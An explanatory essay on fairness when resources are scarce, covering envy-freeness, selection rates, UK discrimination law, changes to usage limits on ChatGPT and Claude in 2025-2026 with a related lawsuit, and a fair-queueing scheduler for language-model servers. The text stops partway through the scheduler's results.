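# Fairness when an AI system cannot give every user what they ask for

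## Why some requests must be refused, and in what sense that is discrimination

Fair allocation is the problem of dividing something among people who together want more than there is. Hospitals face this problem with specialist appointments, schools with places on special programmes, research funders with grants, and companies that run AI models with computing time. Software now makes or prepares many of these decisions, often using a predictor, which is a model that estimates something unknown about a person, such as their chance of falling ill.

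Two bodies of research bear on the problem. Fair division, a branch of mathematics and economics that goes back to the 1940s, studies how to share goods so that everyone can accept their portion as fair. Algorithmic fairness, a younger field that grew quickly after a 2016 dispute over risk scores for criminal defendants, compares how a model treats different groups of people. Researchers have combined the two less often than one might expect. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) criticizes most tools for fair machine learning for ignoring how much of a resource is available.

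### Ten places and a hundred people

Suppose a clinic has ten places on a programme and a hundred people each want one. The clinic's capacity, the number of requests it can grant, is ten, so ninety people will go without. The clinic can still choose its allocation rule, the procedure for deciding who gets a place.

A queue admits the first ten to arrive and turns away people who heard late or who work during opening hours. A score, such as predicted risk of illness, turns away the ninety people with the lowest estimates, some of which are wrong. A price that only ten people will pay turns away those who want the place less and those who have less money, and the payments alone do not show which reason applied to whom. A lottery turns away ninety people at random.

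A queue and a risk score can select very different people. If each selects ten people from the same 100, and order of arrival is unrelated to risk of illness, the two groups will have one person in common on average (10 × 10 / 100).

### Envy

Fair-division research has an exact test for the complaint the ninety might make. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have what someone else received. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018) note in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* that no allocation is envy-free when there are fewer items than people, because somebody gets nothing.

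Suppose n people each want one place, and a deterministic rule (one that leaves nothing to chance) allocates k identical places, where k is at least one and less than n. At least one person gets a place and at least one gets none. Anyone without a place would rather have what a person with a place has, so the allocation is not envy-free. This is true whether the rule follows a well-founded medical score or a corrupt official's preferences, because the proof does not depend on the rule's reasons.

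The proof does not apply when nothing is handed out, because with k = 0 there is nothing to envy. Manurangsi and Suksompong exclude that case by requiring every item to be distributed, but a real clinic can cancel its programme. The proof also does not apply to people's prospects before an equal lottery, when everyone has the same one-in-ten chance and so nobody prefers another person's. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) calls this ex-ante envy-freeness. It concerns only what people can expect, and after the draw the ninety who lose still envy the ten who win. Randomising is nonetheless the usual remedy when there is a single valuable item, according to the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022).

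The result depends on the places being indivisible. For divisible goods, such as land or computing time, an envy-free division always exists. If a hundred people share ten hours of computing time equally, each gets six minutes and nobody envies anyone else. But six minutes may be worthless to someone whose job takes an hour, so the shortage remains in another form.

More supply does not always end envy either when the items differ. Manurangsi and Suksompong studied people whose tastes vary at random. For large groups, an envy-free allocation almost certainly exists if the number of items is an exact multiple of the number of people, with at least two items per person, but is unlikely to exist if the division leaves a sizeable remainder, even when there are several times more items than people.

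Researchers have responded with weaker standards, such as envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy that would disappear if the envied person gave up one item. This standard is useful when people receive several items each. In the clinic nobody receives more than one place, so every allocation meets the standard, including one that gives all ten places to the director's friends.

### The same arithmetic for groups

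Most disputes about AI and fairness concern groups, and the counting carries over. The selection rate is the share of a group, or of everyone, that receives the thing. The overall selection rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the population:

r = w_A · r_A + w_B · r_B

Suppose 60 of the hundred people belong to group A and 40 to group B, and let r_A and r_B be the shares of each group that get a place. If the clinic fills all ten places, then 0.6 · r_A + 0.4 · r_B = 0.10. Equal rates of 10 per cent mean six places for A and four for B. If the clinic raises B's rate to 15 per cent, B gets six places and A's rate drops to 6.7 per cent. Each percentage point that B gains lowers A's rate by w_B / w_A points, where w is a group's share of the hundred people; here that is two thirds of a point. Goethals and colleagues build their analysis on this identity,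 which means that at full capacity one group's rate can rise only if another's falls. To raise B's rate to 15 per cent and keep A's at 10, the clinic would have to increase its capacity by two places.

Demographic parity, the requirement that every group have the same selection rate, can therefore be met, but meeting it does not change the number of refusals. If the rate is 10 per cent in each group, 54 people from A and 36 from B are still refused.

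A system can also equalise the rates by wasting places. Suppose eight places have gone to A (13.3 per cent) and two to B (5 per cent). Moving two places from A to B equalises the rates at 10 per cent. Taking five places from A and deliberately leaving them empty also equalises the rates, but at 5 per cent. The literature calls this levelling down, which means harming the better-off group purely for the sake of equality. Goethals and colleagues agree with earlier critics that levelling down is a poor way to be fair, but they distinguish it from taking places from one group to give them to another, which is often necessary under shortage.

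Economists would call leaving places empty Pareto-inefficient. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no other possible allocation would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If only five of the ten places are filled, five more people could get places without anyone losing theirs. The queue, the score, the price and the lottery are all efficient if they fill all ten places and people cannot resell them, because nobody else could then get a place unless someone lost one. Cancelling the programme ends envy but is inefficient because it leaves every place empty. Pareto efficiency rules out waste but does not determine who should get the places.

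Max-min fairness goes further and favours some recipients over others. It gives the worst-off party as much as the supply allows. If two people with equal needs share 12 hours of machine time, a split of 6 and 6 is better than one of 8 and 4, because the smaller share is 6 hours instead of 4. When groups share a fixed capacity, this rule leads to equality between them. Goethals and colleagues prove this by showing that if any group were better off than the worst-off one, moving a little of its share to the worst-off group would raise the minimum, so the minimum is highest when all groups are equal. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for fairness, gives the same result for any measure that rises with the selection rate. When places cannot be divided, the result holds up to rounding.

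Much then depends on what counts as a benefit. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) treats each group as one party and counts only the places that go to people who actually have the condition in question. If f(x) is the chance that person x receives a place, and y is 1 if that person has the condition and 0 otherwise, then a group's benefit is the average of f(x) · y over its members. The max-min rule picks the f that makes the smallest group benefit as large as possible.

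Suppose a clinic has ten places to divide between two groups of 50. A place given to group A reaches a sick person eight times in ten, but a place given to group B does so only two times in ten, because the clinic has poorer records on B. If benefit is measured in places, each group gets five. If it is measured in sick people reached, A gets two places and B gets eight, for an expected 1.6 sick people reached in each group. Giving all ten places to A would reach an expected eight sick people, none of them in B. The first two divisions are each max-min fair by their own measure, so recommending max-min fairness without naming the measure leaves most of the decision unmade.

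### Three impossibilities

The statement that an AI system "cannot be fair to everyone" can rest on any of three facts, and writers often run them together.

The fact behind the clinic example is shortage: when requests outnumber units, some requests fail under every rule.

Even when supply is ample, several reasonable statistical tests of fairness cannot all hold for one predictor, except in special cases.

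Two users of a shared system may also want incompatible things from it. At least one of them will then not get their way, even though no resource has run out.

Ninety more places would end the clinic's shortage, but not the conflict between fairness measures. The theorem behind that conflict, which *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* explains, has conditions about the predictor's accuracy and the groups' base rates (the share of each group that truly has the predicted property), but none about capacity. With a hundred places, the clinic would just not need the scores to ration them. Some scholars doubt that this conflict should be called an impossibility of fairness. Green and Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, think that treating clashing statistics this way is "mistaking the map for the territory". That objection does not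 apply to the counting argument, which is about places and people and involves no statistical measure of fairness.

Separating users would resolve conflicts between opposite wishes. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mention Yampolskiy's proposal for "personal universes", simulated worlds that would spare people from having to combine their preferences into one. They present it as more of a conceptual answer than a practical one. If there is too little computing power to give each user a separate world or a separate copy of a system, the problem becomes a shortage of computing power instead of a conflict of wishes.

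The distinction matters for reading the literature on the limits of AI, because the best-known surveys do not discuss unfairness caused by shortage. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems by mechanism and list the fairness theorem under trade-offs, next to Arrow's theorem on voting, citing papers on conflicting measures. Their survey traces most impossibility results to "capacity disparity", a term that could be mistaken for shortage but refers to a mismatch in size between related objects, such as a learner's finite experience and the far larger set of models that would fit it. One of the survey's own theorems does involve a scarce resource, which the copies of a mistakenly copied agent compete for, but it concludes that neither copy can perfectly control the other.

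Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, likewise bases the discussion of unfairness on results about conflicting measures. The paper's discussion of the values an AI system should follow is about opposite wishes. It quotes the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument that human values are irreconcilably inconsistent, so any single goal for a machine would conflict strongly with many people's values. Neither survey contains a proof that a shortage makes an AI system unfair.

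### Two senses of discrimination

"To discriminate" can mean to tell apart, as when a test discriminates between two diseases. In this sense, scarcity makes discrimination unavoidable. If a hundred people apply for ten places, some fact separates the ten who get a place from the ninety who do not, even if it is only the result of a lottery draw.

The moral and legal sense is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a generic definition, on which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a person because of a trait they have. Discrimination in this sense may be permissible. Philosophers disagree about which traits count. On the broadest view any trait does, even the colour of the hospital where someone was born. A common objection is that an employer who chooses between applicants by flipping a coin disadvantages the loser for an arbitrary reason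 but does not discriminate. Many therefore restrict the definition to socially salient traits such as race, sex or religion, which shape how people treat one another across many areas of life.

Others restrict it further, to traits of disadvantaged groups. This choice matters for the weighted sum above, where every place moved to group B comes from group A. If any socially salient trait counts, a member of A who loses a place because of one can complain of discrimination, but if only traits of disadvantaged groups count, that person can complain only if A is disadvantaged.

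Philosophers also disagree about what makes discrimination wrong when it is wrong. On some accounts, the wrong is the harm it does. But every rule leaves ninety people without a place, so that loss alone cannot distinguish wrongful refusals from others. A harm account therefore needs a further harm, such as humiliation or a contribution to a group's wider disadvantage. On other accounts, the wrong is disrespect. In the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's version, this means failing to give a person's interests the same weight as other people's. An equal lottery gives everyone's interests the same weight, even though it refuses ninety people. A score can do so too, if its designers have taken everyone's interests seriously.

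The law defines discrimination more precisely. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine protected characteristics: sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy and maternity. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of one of these. Indirect discrimination concerns a rule that applies to everybody but puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the person who complains, at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless whoever applies it can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In a 2017 judgment, the UK Supreme Court described the ban on indirect discrimination as one way of trying to "level the playing field".

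A clinic that kept its ten places for men would discriminate directly. A queue that opens only online may put older people at a disadvantage, and a score that gives points for a school diploma may disadvantage a racial group whose members have had less chance to finish school. Both would need a justification. Poverty is not on the Act's list, so a price that excludes poor people raises an issue under these provisions only where poverty goes together with a characteristic that is on the list. An equal lottery among the hundred people gives members of every group the same chance. A single draw can still favour one group, but with 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, all ten places would go to group A only about once in 230 draws.

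The lottery leaves ninety people without a place, but it does not treat anyone worse because of a protected characteristic or use a criterion that disadvantages any group, so scarcity alone does not entail wrongful discrimination. Scarcity does not excuse it either. Under the Act's section on direct discrimination, proportionate means is a defence only for age, and a shortage of places is no defence. For indirect discrimination, a clinic could argue that giving its few places to the sickest patients is a legitimate aim. It would still have to show that its criterion was a proportionate way of doing so, and it could not rely on the shortage for that, because the shortage does not explain why these ninety people were refused rather than others.

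## Usage limits on Claude and ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

Companies that sell access to AI models face a version of the clinic's problem. They can divide their computing time among all their subscribers, so they usually refuse a request by telling the user that they have reached a limit and must wait or pay more. Between August 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed these limits many times, and most of the changes favoured some users over others.

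### OpenAI's order of priority

OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, and users soon complained about tighter limits and the withdrawal of the older GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and then posted an order of priority on X, which The Stack reproduced on 12 August. OpenAI would first ensure that paying ChatGPT users got more total usage than they had before GPT-5. It would then meet demand through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the models, up to the capacity it had already allocated or promised. After that it would improve the free version of ChatGPT, and only then serve new API demand. Altman estimated that OpenAI had room for about 30 per cent growth in API use.

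This order depends on who came first as well as on price. Service for free users ranked above service for new business customers who were ready to pay, because those customers came later, as in a queue. VentureBeat likewise expected companies without an existing contract to wait longer.

Payment mattered more in how OpenAI divided access among ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI raised the limit on GPT-5's "thinking" mode from 200 to 3,000 queries a week, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman outlines ChatGPT fixes amid subscription cancellation warnings* (2025). Free users got no increase in their GPT-5 limits that week, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, and OpenAI kept another model, GPT-4.5, for its most expensive plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. If most users stay well below the limit, raising it fifteenfold, even during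 a shortage, adds far less than fifteen times the computing load.

### Quotas by session and by week

In 2025, Anthropic already had a session quota, which limited how much a subscriber could use Claude in a five-hour period. A session quota stops a few people from taking most of the capacity at one time, but it disadvantages people who work in long bursts. A programmer who reaches the limit after two hours must stop until the quota resets, even if they had not used Claude in the previous week.

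In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly quotas from 28 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) describes two of them, one for all models and one for Opus 4, then the company's most capable model. A weekly quota disadvantages people who use the service heavily every day. It also disadvantages people whose workload varies from week to week, because unused allowance does not carry over.

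Anthropic defended the change on grounds of fairness. In an email to subscribers, reproduced on a discussion page titled *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, the company complained that some people shared accounts, resold access or ran its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock. It promised "a more equitable experience for all users" and expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 per cent of them. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

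Many developers replied that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done, VentureBeat reported. They had a point, because the weekly quota restricted two different kinds of use in the same way. Reselling access broke the rules, and Anthropic could have closed those accounts. Running Claude all night was a use that Anthropic itself called "remarkable" and wanted to enable. But cutting the largest shares to protect everyone else's resembles max-min fairness. Whether the other 95 per cent gained much depends on how much capacity the heaviest users had been taking, and one customer's bill is weak evidence of that.

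### Peak hours

Demand for computing varies over the day, and a company cannot save a chip's idle hours for later. Suppose a data centre can serve 100 requests an hour and receives 130 in a busy hour and 70 in a quiet one. If users move 30 of the busy hour's requests to the quiet one, the centre can serve them all. A rule that shifts demand can therefore reduce refusals, which no rule could do for the clinic's ten places.

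Anthropic first tried rewarding people for using Claude at less busy times. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled the five-hour quota outside the busiest weekday hours, which Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) gives as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. The offer included free users, and the extra usage did not count towards weekly limits.

On 26 March, with the offer still running, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic announced on X that the session quotas of free, Pro and Max accounts would now run down faster during those same hours. (Pro was the basic paid plan, and Max came in two larger sizes, 5x and 20x.) Weekly quotas did not change. Under this kind of time-of-day weighting, a request that normally uses an amount u of a session quota Q uses w · u at busy times, so a user can make Q / (w · u) requests instead of Q / u. With a weight w of 1.5, for example, someone who could have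 made 60 requests can make only 40.

Claw Times quotes Shihipar's estimate that about 7 per cent of users, especially Pro subscribers, would now hit session limits they would not have hit before. PiunikaWeb reported that the figure was only about 2 per cent on Max 20x, the most expensive plan, and that the explanation followed days of unanswered complaints. The time of day therefore made little difference to most Max 20x subscribers, who paid ten times as much as Pro subscribers.

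The rule also affected people differently depending on where they lived. For someone working nine to five, the peak covered five working hours in New York, two in San Francisco, and five in London, or four once British clocks had gone forward on 29 March. In Delhi and Tokyo it began after the working day had ended. Shihipar advised people to move computing-heavy background jobs to quieter hours. That helps with work that can run unattended, but it doesn't help someone who needs to discuss each answer with Claude before asking the next question, or whose employer or children determine when they can work.

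### The SpaceX deal and Claude Fable 5

The peak-hour rule lasted until May 2026, when Anthropic obtained more computing capacity. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. On the same day it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans, and removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max. It also raised the API limits for its Opus models.

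If a session quota doubles but the weekly limit stays the same, a subscriber may just reach the weekly limit sooner, so from 13 May Anthropic raised weekly limits too. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a 50 per cent increase, which the company later extended to 19 July. The offer excluded free plans, which did not include Claude Code.

Until 19 July, all paying subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly quota on Claude Fable 5, a more demanding model. Willison (2026) recalls that Anthropic had wanted to learn more about demand and available computing before promising subscribers cheap access for longer. Willison attributes the repeated extensions of this access to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar strength.

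The extra usage ended on 20 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* calls this a cut of 33 per cent, because the weekly quota fell from 150 per cent of its normal size to 100. Max subscribers could still use half of the quota for Fable 5, so their Fable allowance fell from 75 per cent of a normal week's quota to 50. Pro subscribers lost their included access to Fable 5. They received a single credit of $100 and after that had to pay by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word.

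Tech2 reports prices of $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. The credit would cover, for example, five million tokens of reading and one million of writing. Anthropic explained that demand for Fable 5 had been hard to predict and that it was still securing computing capacity. With this change, the price tier determined which model a person could use within a subscription, as well as how much they could use it. The change disadvantaged people who could afford about $20 a month but not $100.

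### The lawsuit over "20x more usage"

Buyers cannot easily judge a price tier if they do not know what it contains. On 14 June 2026 a subscriber, Karl Kahn, sued Anthropic in a federal court in California over its description of the Max plans, and another subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case. On its sales pages, Anthropic had offered "5x more usage than Pro" for $100 a month and "20x more usage than Pro" for $200, and advertised the larger plan as a saving of 50 per cent.

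The plaintiffs' figures come from Anthropic, which emailed Pro, Max 5x and Max 20x subscribers separately when it introduced weekly quotas in July 2025. Each email estimated the hours of use that most people on that plan could expect. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) compares the three estimates. The table's last column divides each plan's monthly price by its actual multiple of Pro, taking Pro's price as $20.

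| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised multiple of Pro | Hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model | Actual weekly multiple | Price of one Pro-sized weekly quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 40–80 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | 140–280 | 3.5 | $29 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | 240–480 | 6 | $33 |

A weekly quota can exceed the 168 hours in a week because subscribers can run several copies of Claude Code at once. On these figures, each hour of the weekly quota cost more on the higher-priced plans, although Anthropic had advertised a discount. The gap was wider for Opus 4, where Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x but gave only 1.1 to 1.6 times as many hours.

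Both sides could accept the arithmetic, because Max 20x's session and weekly quotas were different multiples of Pro's. A Max 20x subscriber had 20 times Pro's quota in each five-hour session but only six times its quota in a week. A Max 20x subscriber who used up every session would therefore reach the weekly limit in less than a third as many sessions as a Pro subscriber who did the same. Kahn found that one full session could use 15 per cent of the week's allowance, so seven such sessions would exhaust it.

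The figures are limited as evidence because they are estimates for one model from July 2025, and Kahn did not buy Max 20x until April 2026.

Anthropic moved to dismiss the case, arguing that its terms clearly referred to use per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer (Mealey's, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also argued that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*).

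Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on that motion on 6 November 2026. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Tse reasoned that people who pay by the month could plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage per month, and that they do not get it. Anthropic's sales page mentioned usage limits, but the explanation that the multiples applied to single sessions was two links away, according to the order as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

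Tse let the claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead, along with Smith's claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under that Act because Kahn had not given enough detail to show personal rather than commercial use. Tse also dismissed the claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The plaintiffs could amend the dismissed claims. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) gives the deadline as 2 December, with Anthropic's answer due on 16 December if they did not amend.

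The ruling did not establish that Anthropic misled anyone, because at this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Tse also did not decide whether other subscribers may join as a class, or what anyone might receive. The surviving claims concern how Anthropic described its quotas, not whether it divided its capacity fairly. If Anthropic had advertised "six times Pro's weekly usage" and delivered it, these plaintiffs would have had little to sue over.

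### The replacement plan and the position in December 2026

On 30 October, a week before the ruling, Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra. Prices and weekly allowances did not change, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic now describes Max as five times Pro per session and per week, and Ultra as ten times Pro per week. At these multiples, each Pro-sized weekly quota costs $20 a month on all three plans, so buying a larger plan no longer brings a discount or a surcharge.

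The new weekly multiples of five and ten are higher than the plaintiffs' figures of 3.5 and six. Since the renaming did not change the allowances, either Anthropic had raised them earlier or the two sets of figures measure different things.

Verified Ultra subscribers no longer have a five-hour limit, while Pro and Max subscribers still do. Anthropic verifies accounts automatically to guard against fraud, using signs such as payment history (林, 2026, *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*). New subscribers may therefore pay the full $200 and still have to stop when they reach the five-hour limit. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly quota on Anthropic's Fable models, now up to version 5.2.

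OpenAI returned to a five-hour cap in August 2026. At the end of October it doubled the allowances on its more expensive plans, as 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reported. By 1 December it had merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex into one. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports that users of GPT-6.2 could reach their limit up to 40 per cent faster because of the revised policy, so an allowance that used to last 140 minutes could last only 100. A shared allowance is worst for people who use both products heavily, because work in one now reduces what they can do in the other. Subscribers also complained that they could not tell how much work they could do with a given amount of usage.

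### Access for chosen customers

A company can also ration by deciding who may use a product at all. OpenAI did this in a mild form in August 2025, when it ranked existing API customers ahead of new ones. Anthropic does it by price, giving Ultra subscribers priority access to new models and features (梦瑶, 2026, *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”*). In a stricter form, the company picks a few organisations and everyone else waits, however much they would pay. This disadvantages small organisations and newcomers, who have had less chance to build a relationship with the company.

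A company may restrict a release for reasons other than a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic opened a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification for how AI agents should operate physical devices, to a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. Sharing a document with more readers takes almost no computing capacity, so a shortage cannot explain that restriction. The reason is harder to identify for a new model, because each additional user needs computing time, but the company may also want to test the model's safety with a small group first. An organisation that is refused access cannot tell from the refusal alone whether more computing capacity would have changed the decision.

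### What a price measures

Price plays some part in most of these rules, and there is a serious case for using it. Having to pay gives people a reason to compare the service with other things they could buy. Someone who would use Claude only to pass the time will probably not pay $200 a month, which leaves capacity for someone whose work depends on it. Charging also raises money for new capacity, which a queue or a lottery does not. If the company spends that money on data centres, later users face less of a shortage.

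However, willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Suppose a student with $1,500 a month would pay up to $90 for the Max plan, and a consultant with $15,000 a month would pay up to $150. At a price of $100, the consultant subscribes and the student does not, although the student was willing to give up 6 per cent of a month's income and the consultant only 1 per cent. The price helps identify who wants the service most among people with similar incomes, but it can rank people in the wrong order when their incomes are very different.

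A flat subscription is also a poor way to find out what people want. Once subscribers have paid, another hour costs them nothing until the quota runs out, so they have no reason to save capacity for important work. The customer who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan showed only that the plan was worth $200 to them. Charging by the token, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 on the Pro plan, makes people weigh each task, but it brings back the student's problem with every request.

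The argument about funding is stronger, though subscriptions can have paid for only part of the expansion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to the filing that 智东西 cites, while its investment in US data centres with the company Fluidstack alone is $50 billion. Investors and lenders advance much of the money because they expect customers to pay later, which is still a reason to charge somebody. But it does not settle how much a company should leave for people who cannot pay. A company could also raise money by giving everyone a free allowance and charging for use above it. The merit of that compromise depends on the size of the free allowance, which OpenAI ranked third among its priorities in August 2025.

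### Whether more capacity ends rationing

New computing capacity removed some limits. Anthropic ended the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for subscribers on both the $20 and $200 plans on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. But within about ten weeks it had tightened the weekly quotas again and begun charging Pro subscribers separately for its new model. At OpenAI, Altman said in August 2025 that the company would roughly double its computing capacity in five months, according to VentureBeat, but ChatGPT subscribers were still running into five-hour limits in December 2026.

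One reason is that each request can come to need more computing. If a company doubles its capacity while the computing needed for an average request triples, it can serve only two thirds as many requests as before. Fable models use up a subscriber's quota faster than other Claude models do, so every subscriber who switches to them adds to demand without asking more questions. Programming agents also add to demand, because a person can read only so many answers in a day but can start several agents and leave them running overnight. Under a flat subscription, this extra use costs the person nothing, so it is hard to say how much capacity a company would need to safely remove every quota.

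However, the changes in limits do not exactly match physical shortages. If Willison is right that a rival's new model led Anthropic to extend access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic must have found the computing power, perhaps by taking it from other uses or spending more. In that case, the limit it had planned was partly a financial decision. The same may be true of the remaining weekly quotas, since a company that charges a flat price has a reason to cap heavy use even when it has spare chips.

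## A scheduler that shares one language-model server among clients

Usage limits cap how much a subscriber can ask for over hours or weeks, but many permitted requests can still reach the same server at once. A program called a scheduler then chooses which requests the server runs next, and the others wait.

### Batches, queues and limits per minute

A language model first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Generating a single answer leaves most of a chip idle, so servers process requests in batches, generating the next token of each answer at every step.

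Most servers use continuous batching. When the server finishes one request, the scheduler can replace it with a waiting one while the rest of the batch keeps running. The server has to keep data in memory for every token of every request in the batch. Memory therefore limits how many requests can run together, and clients compete for room in the batch.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) says that servers typically admit requests first come, first served. Suppose a server can finish 60 requests a minute and one client's software sends 600 at noon. Each person had one place in the clinic's queue, but this client takes 600, so someone who asks a single question a second later waits about ten minutes.

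Many companies therefore limit each client's requests per minute. With a limit of five, the heavy client can no longer fill the queue, and the person with one question gets an answer quickly. But the limit also applies at three in the morning, when the heavy client may be alone on the server. The server then handles only five requests a minute, even though it could handle 60. A scheduler that never leaves capacity idle while requests are waiting is called work-conserving. First come, first served is work-conserving, but a per-minute limit is not.

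Network engineers faced the same choice in the 1980s, when many computers shared one link, and they solved it with fair queueing. If n clients share a link, each can have at least 1/n of it, and whatever one client leaves unused goes to those who want more. This is max-min fairness applied to a stream of traffic. Fair queueing is harder to apply to language models because the length of an answer, unlike that of a network packet, is unknown until the model has written it. Input tokens also take less computation to process than output tokens.

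### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng and colleagues adapted fair queueing to these conditions. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, works as follows:

1. Each client has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When the batch has room, the scheduler looks at the clients with waiting requests, picks the one with the lowest counter and admits its oldest request. It adds w_p to that client's counter for each input token.
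3. Whenever the server writes a token for a client, the scheduler adds w_q to that client's counter.
4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher than that already. If nobody is waiting, the scheduler uses the counter of the client that last left the queue.

The weights w_p and w_q determine how much each input token and each output token counts. Sheng and colleagues followed OpenAI's prices in their tests, setting w_p to 1 and w_q to 2.

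Suppose each request from client A has 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each request from client B has 100 of each. A request from A counts as 1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 2 = 3,000 weighted tokens, and one from B counts as 300. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the server runs one request at a time, both clients always have more requests waiting, and A goes first in a tie.

| Request served | A's counter | B's counter |
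|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| A's first | 3,000 | 0 |
| B's first | 3,000 | 300 |
| B's second | 3,000 | 600 |
| B's third to tenth | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A's second | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The scheduler serves ten of B's requests for each one of A's, and both clients receive the same amount of service. Alternating between them would have given A ten times as much service as B. In a real batch, their requests run at the same time, so the order is less regular.

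The lift in step 4 matters when a client has been away. Suppose B leaves when both counters stand at 3,000, and A's counter reaches 30,000 before B returns. Without the lift, B could run 90 requests in a row before A got another turn. The lift raises B's counter to 30,000, so the two share the server as before. Sheng and colleagues tested a version without the lift, which gave far too much service to a client that had sent little earlier.

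The lift disadvantages occasional users. Someone who has not used the server all day gets no priority over a client that has used it since morning, because the scheduler equalises service only while both are waiting.

### Why the gap cannot grow

Let W_A and W_B be the service that A and B receive during some period, measured in weighted tokens. If both clients have requests waiting throughout that period, then

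|W_A − W_B| ≤ 2U, where U = max(w_p · L_input, w_q · M)

L_input is the largest number of input tokens a request can have, and M is the largest number of tokens that fit in a running batch. U is the larger of the two products. The limit on the gap is the same whether the period lasts a minute or a day.

The proof first shows that, among clients with waiting requests, the highest and lowest counters never differ by more than U. Admitting a request adds at most w_p · L_input, and the scheduler admits requests only from the client with the lowest counter, so admission cannot raise that counter more than U above the others. Writing tokens can raise a client's counter further, but the client had the lowest counter when the scheduler last admitted one of its requests, and its running requests have to fit in memory, so they can add at most w_q · M. The lowest counter never falls in the meantime.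 A returning client's counter also stays within U of the minimum, because the lift raises it only to the current minimum, and if it was already higher, it was within U of the minimum when the client left.

While A and B both have requests waiting, neither counter is lifted, so each counter rises by the amount of service its client receives. A can receive at most 2U more service than B during this period, which happens when A's counter starts U below B's and ends U above it.

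In the main tests, memory held 10,000 tokens, which makes U 20,000 and the guaranteed limit 40,000. An average request in the test data had 136 input and 256 output tokens, which counted as 648 units of service. The guarantee so allows one client to get about 60 average requests ahead of another. That is a large gap for someone with one question, but it is less than 2 per cent of what the server did in an hour.

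No work-conserving scheduler that never interrupts a running request can guarantee a much smaller gap in service. Suppose A's requests fill the whole memory a moment before B's first request arrives. B must then wait while A receives up to w_q · M of service. When output tokens are weighted more heavily than input tokens, the Virtual Token Counter's limit is at most twice this unavoidable gap.

The scheduler also guarantees light users a maximum wait. If a client has nothing running or waiting, its next request starts within 2(n − 1)U / a, where n is the number of clients and a is the server's lowest processing speed. The other clients cannot lengthen this wait by sending more requests.

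### How it performed

Sheng and colleagues replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, on a server running the small model Llama-2-7b. The 27 clients sent a total of 210 requests a minute. The service gap in the table shows how far clients fell behind the best-served one, excluding any shortfall that arose because a client asked for less.

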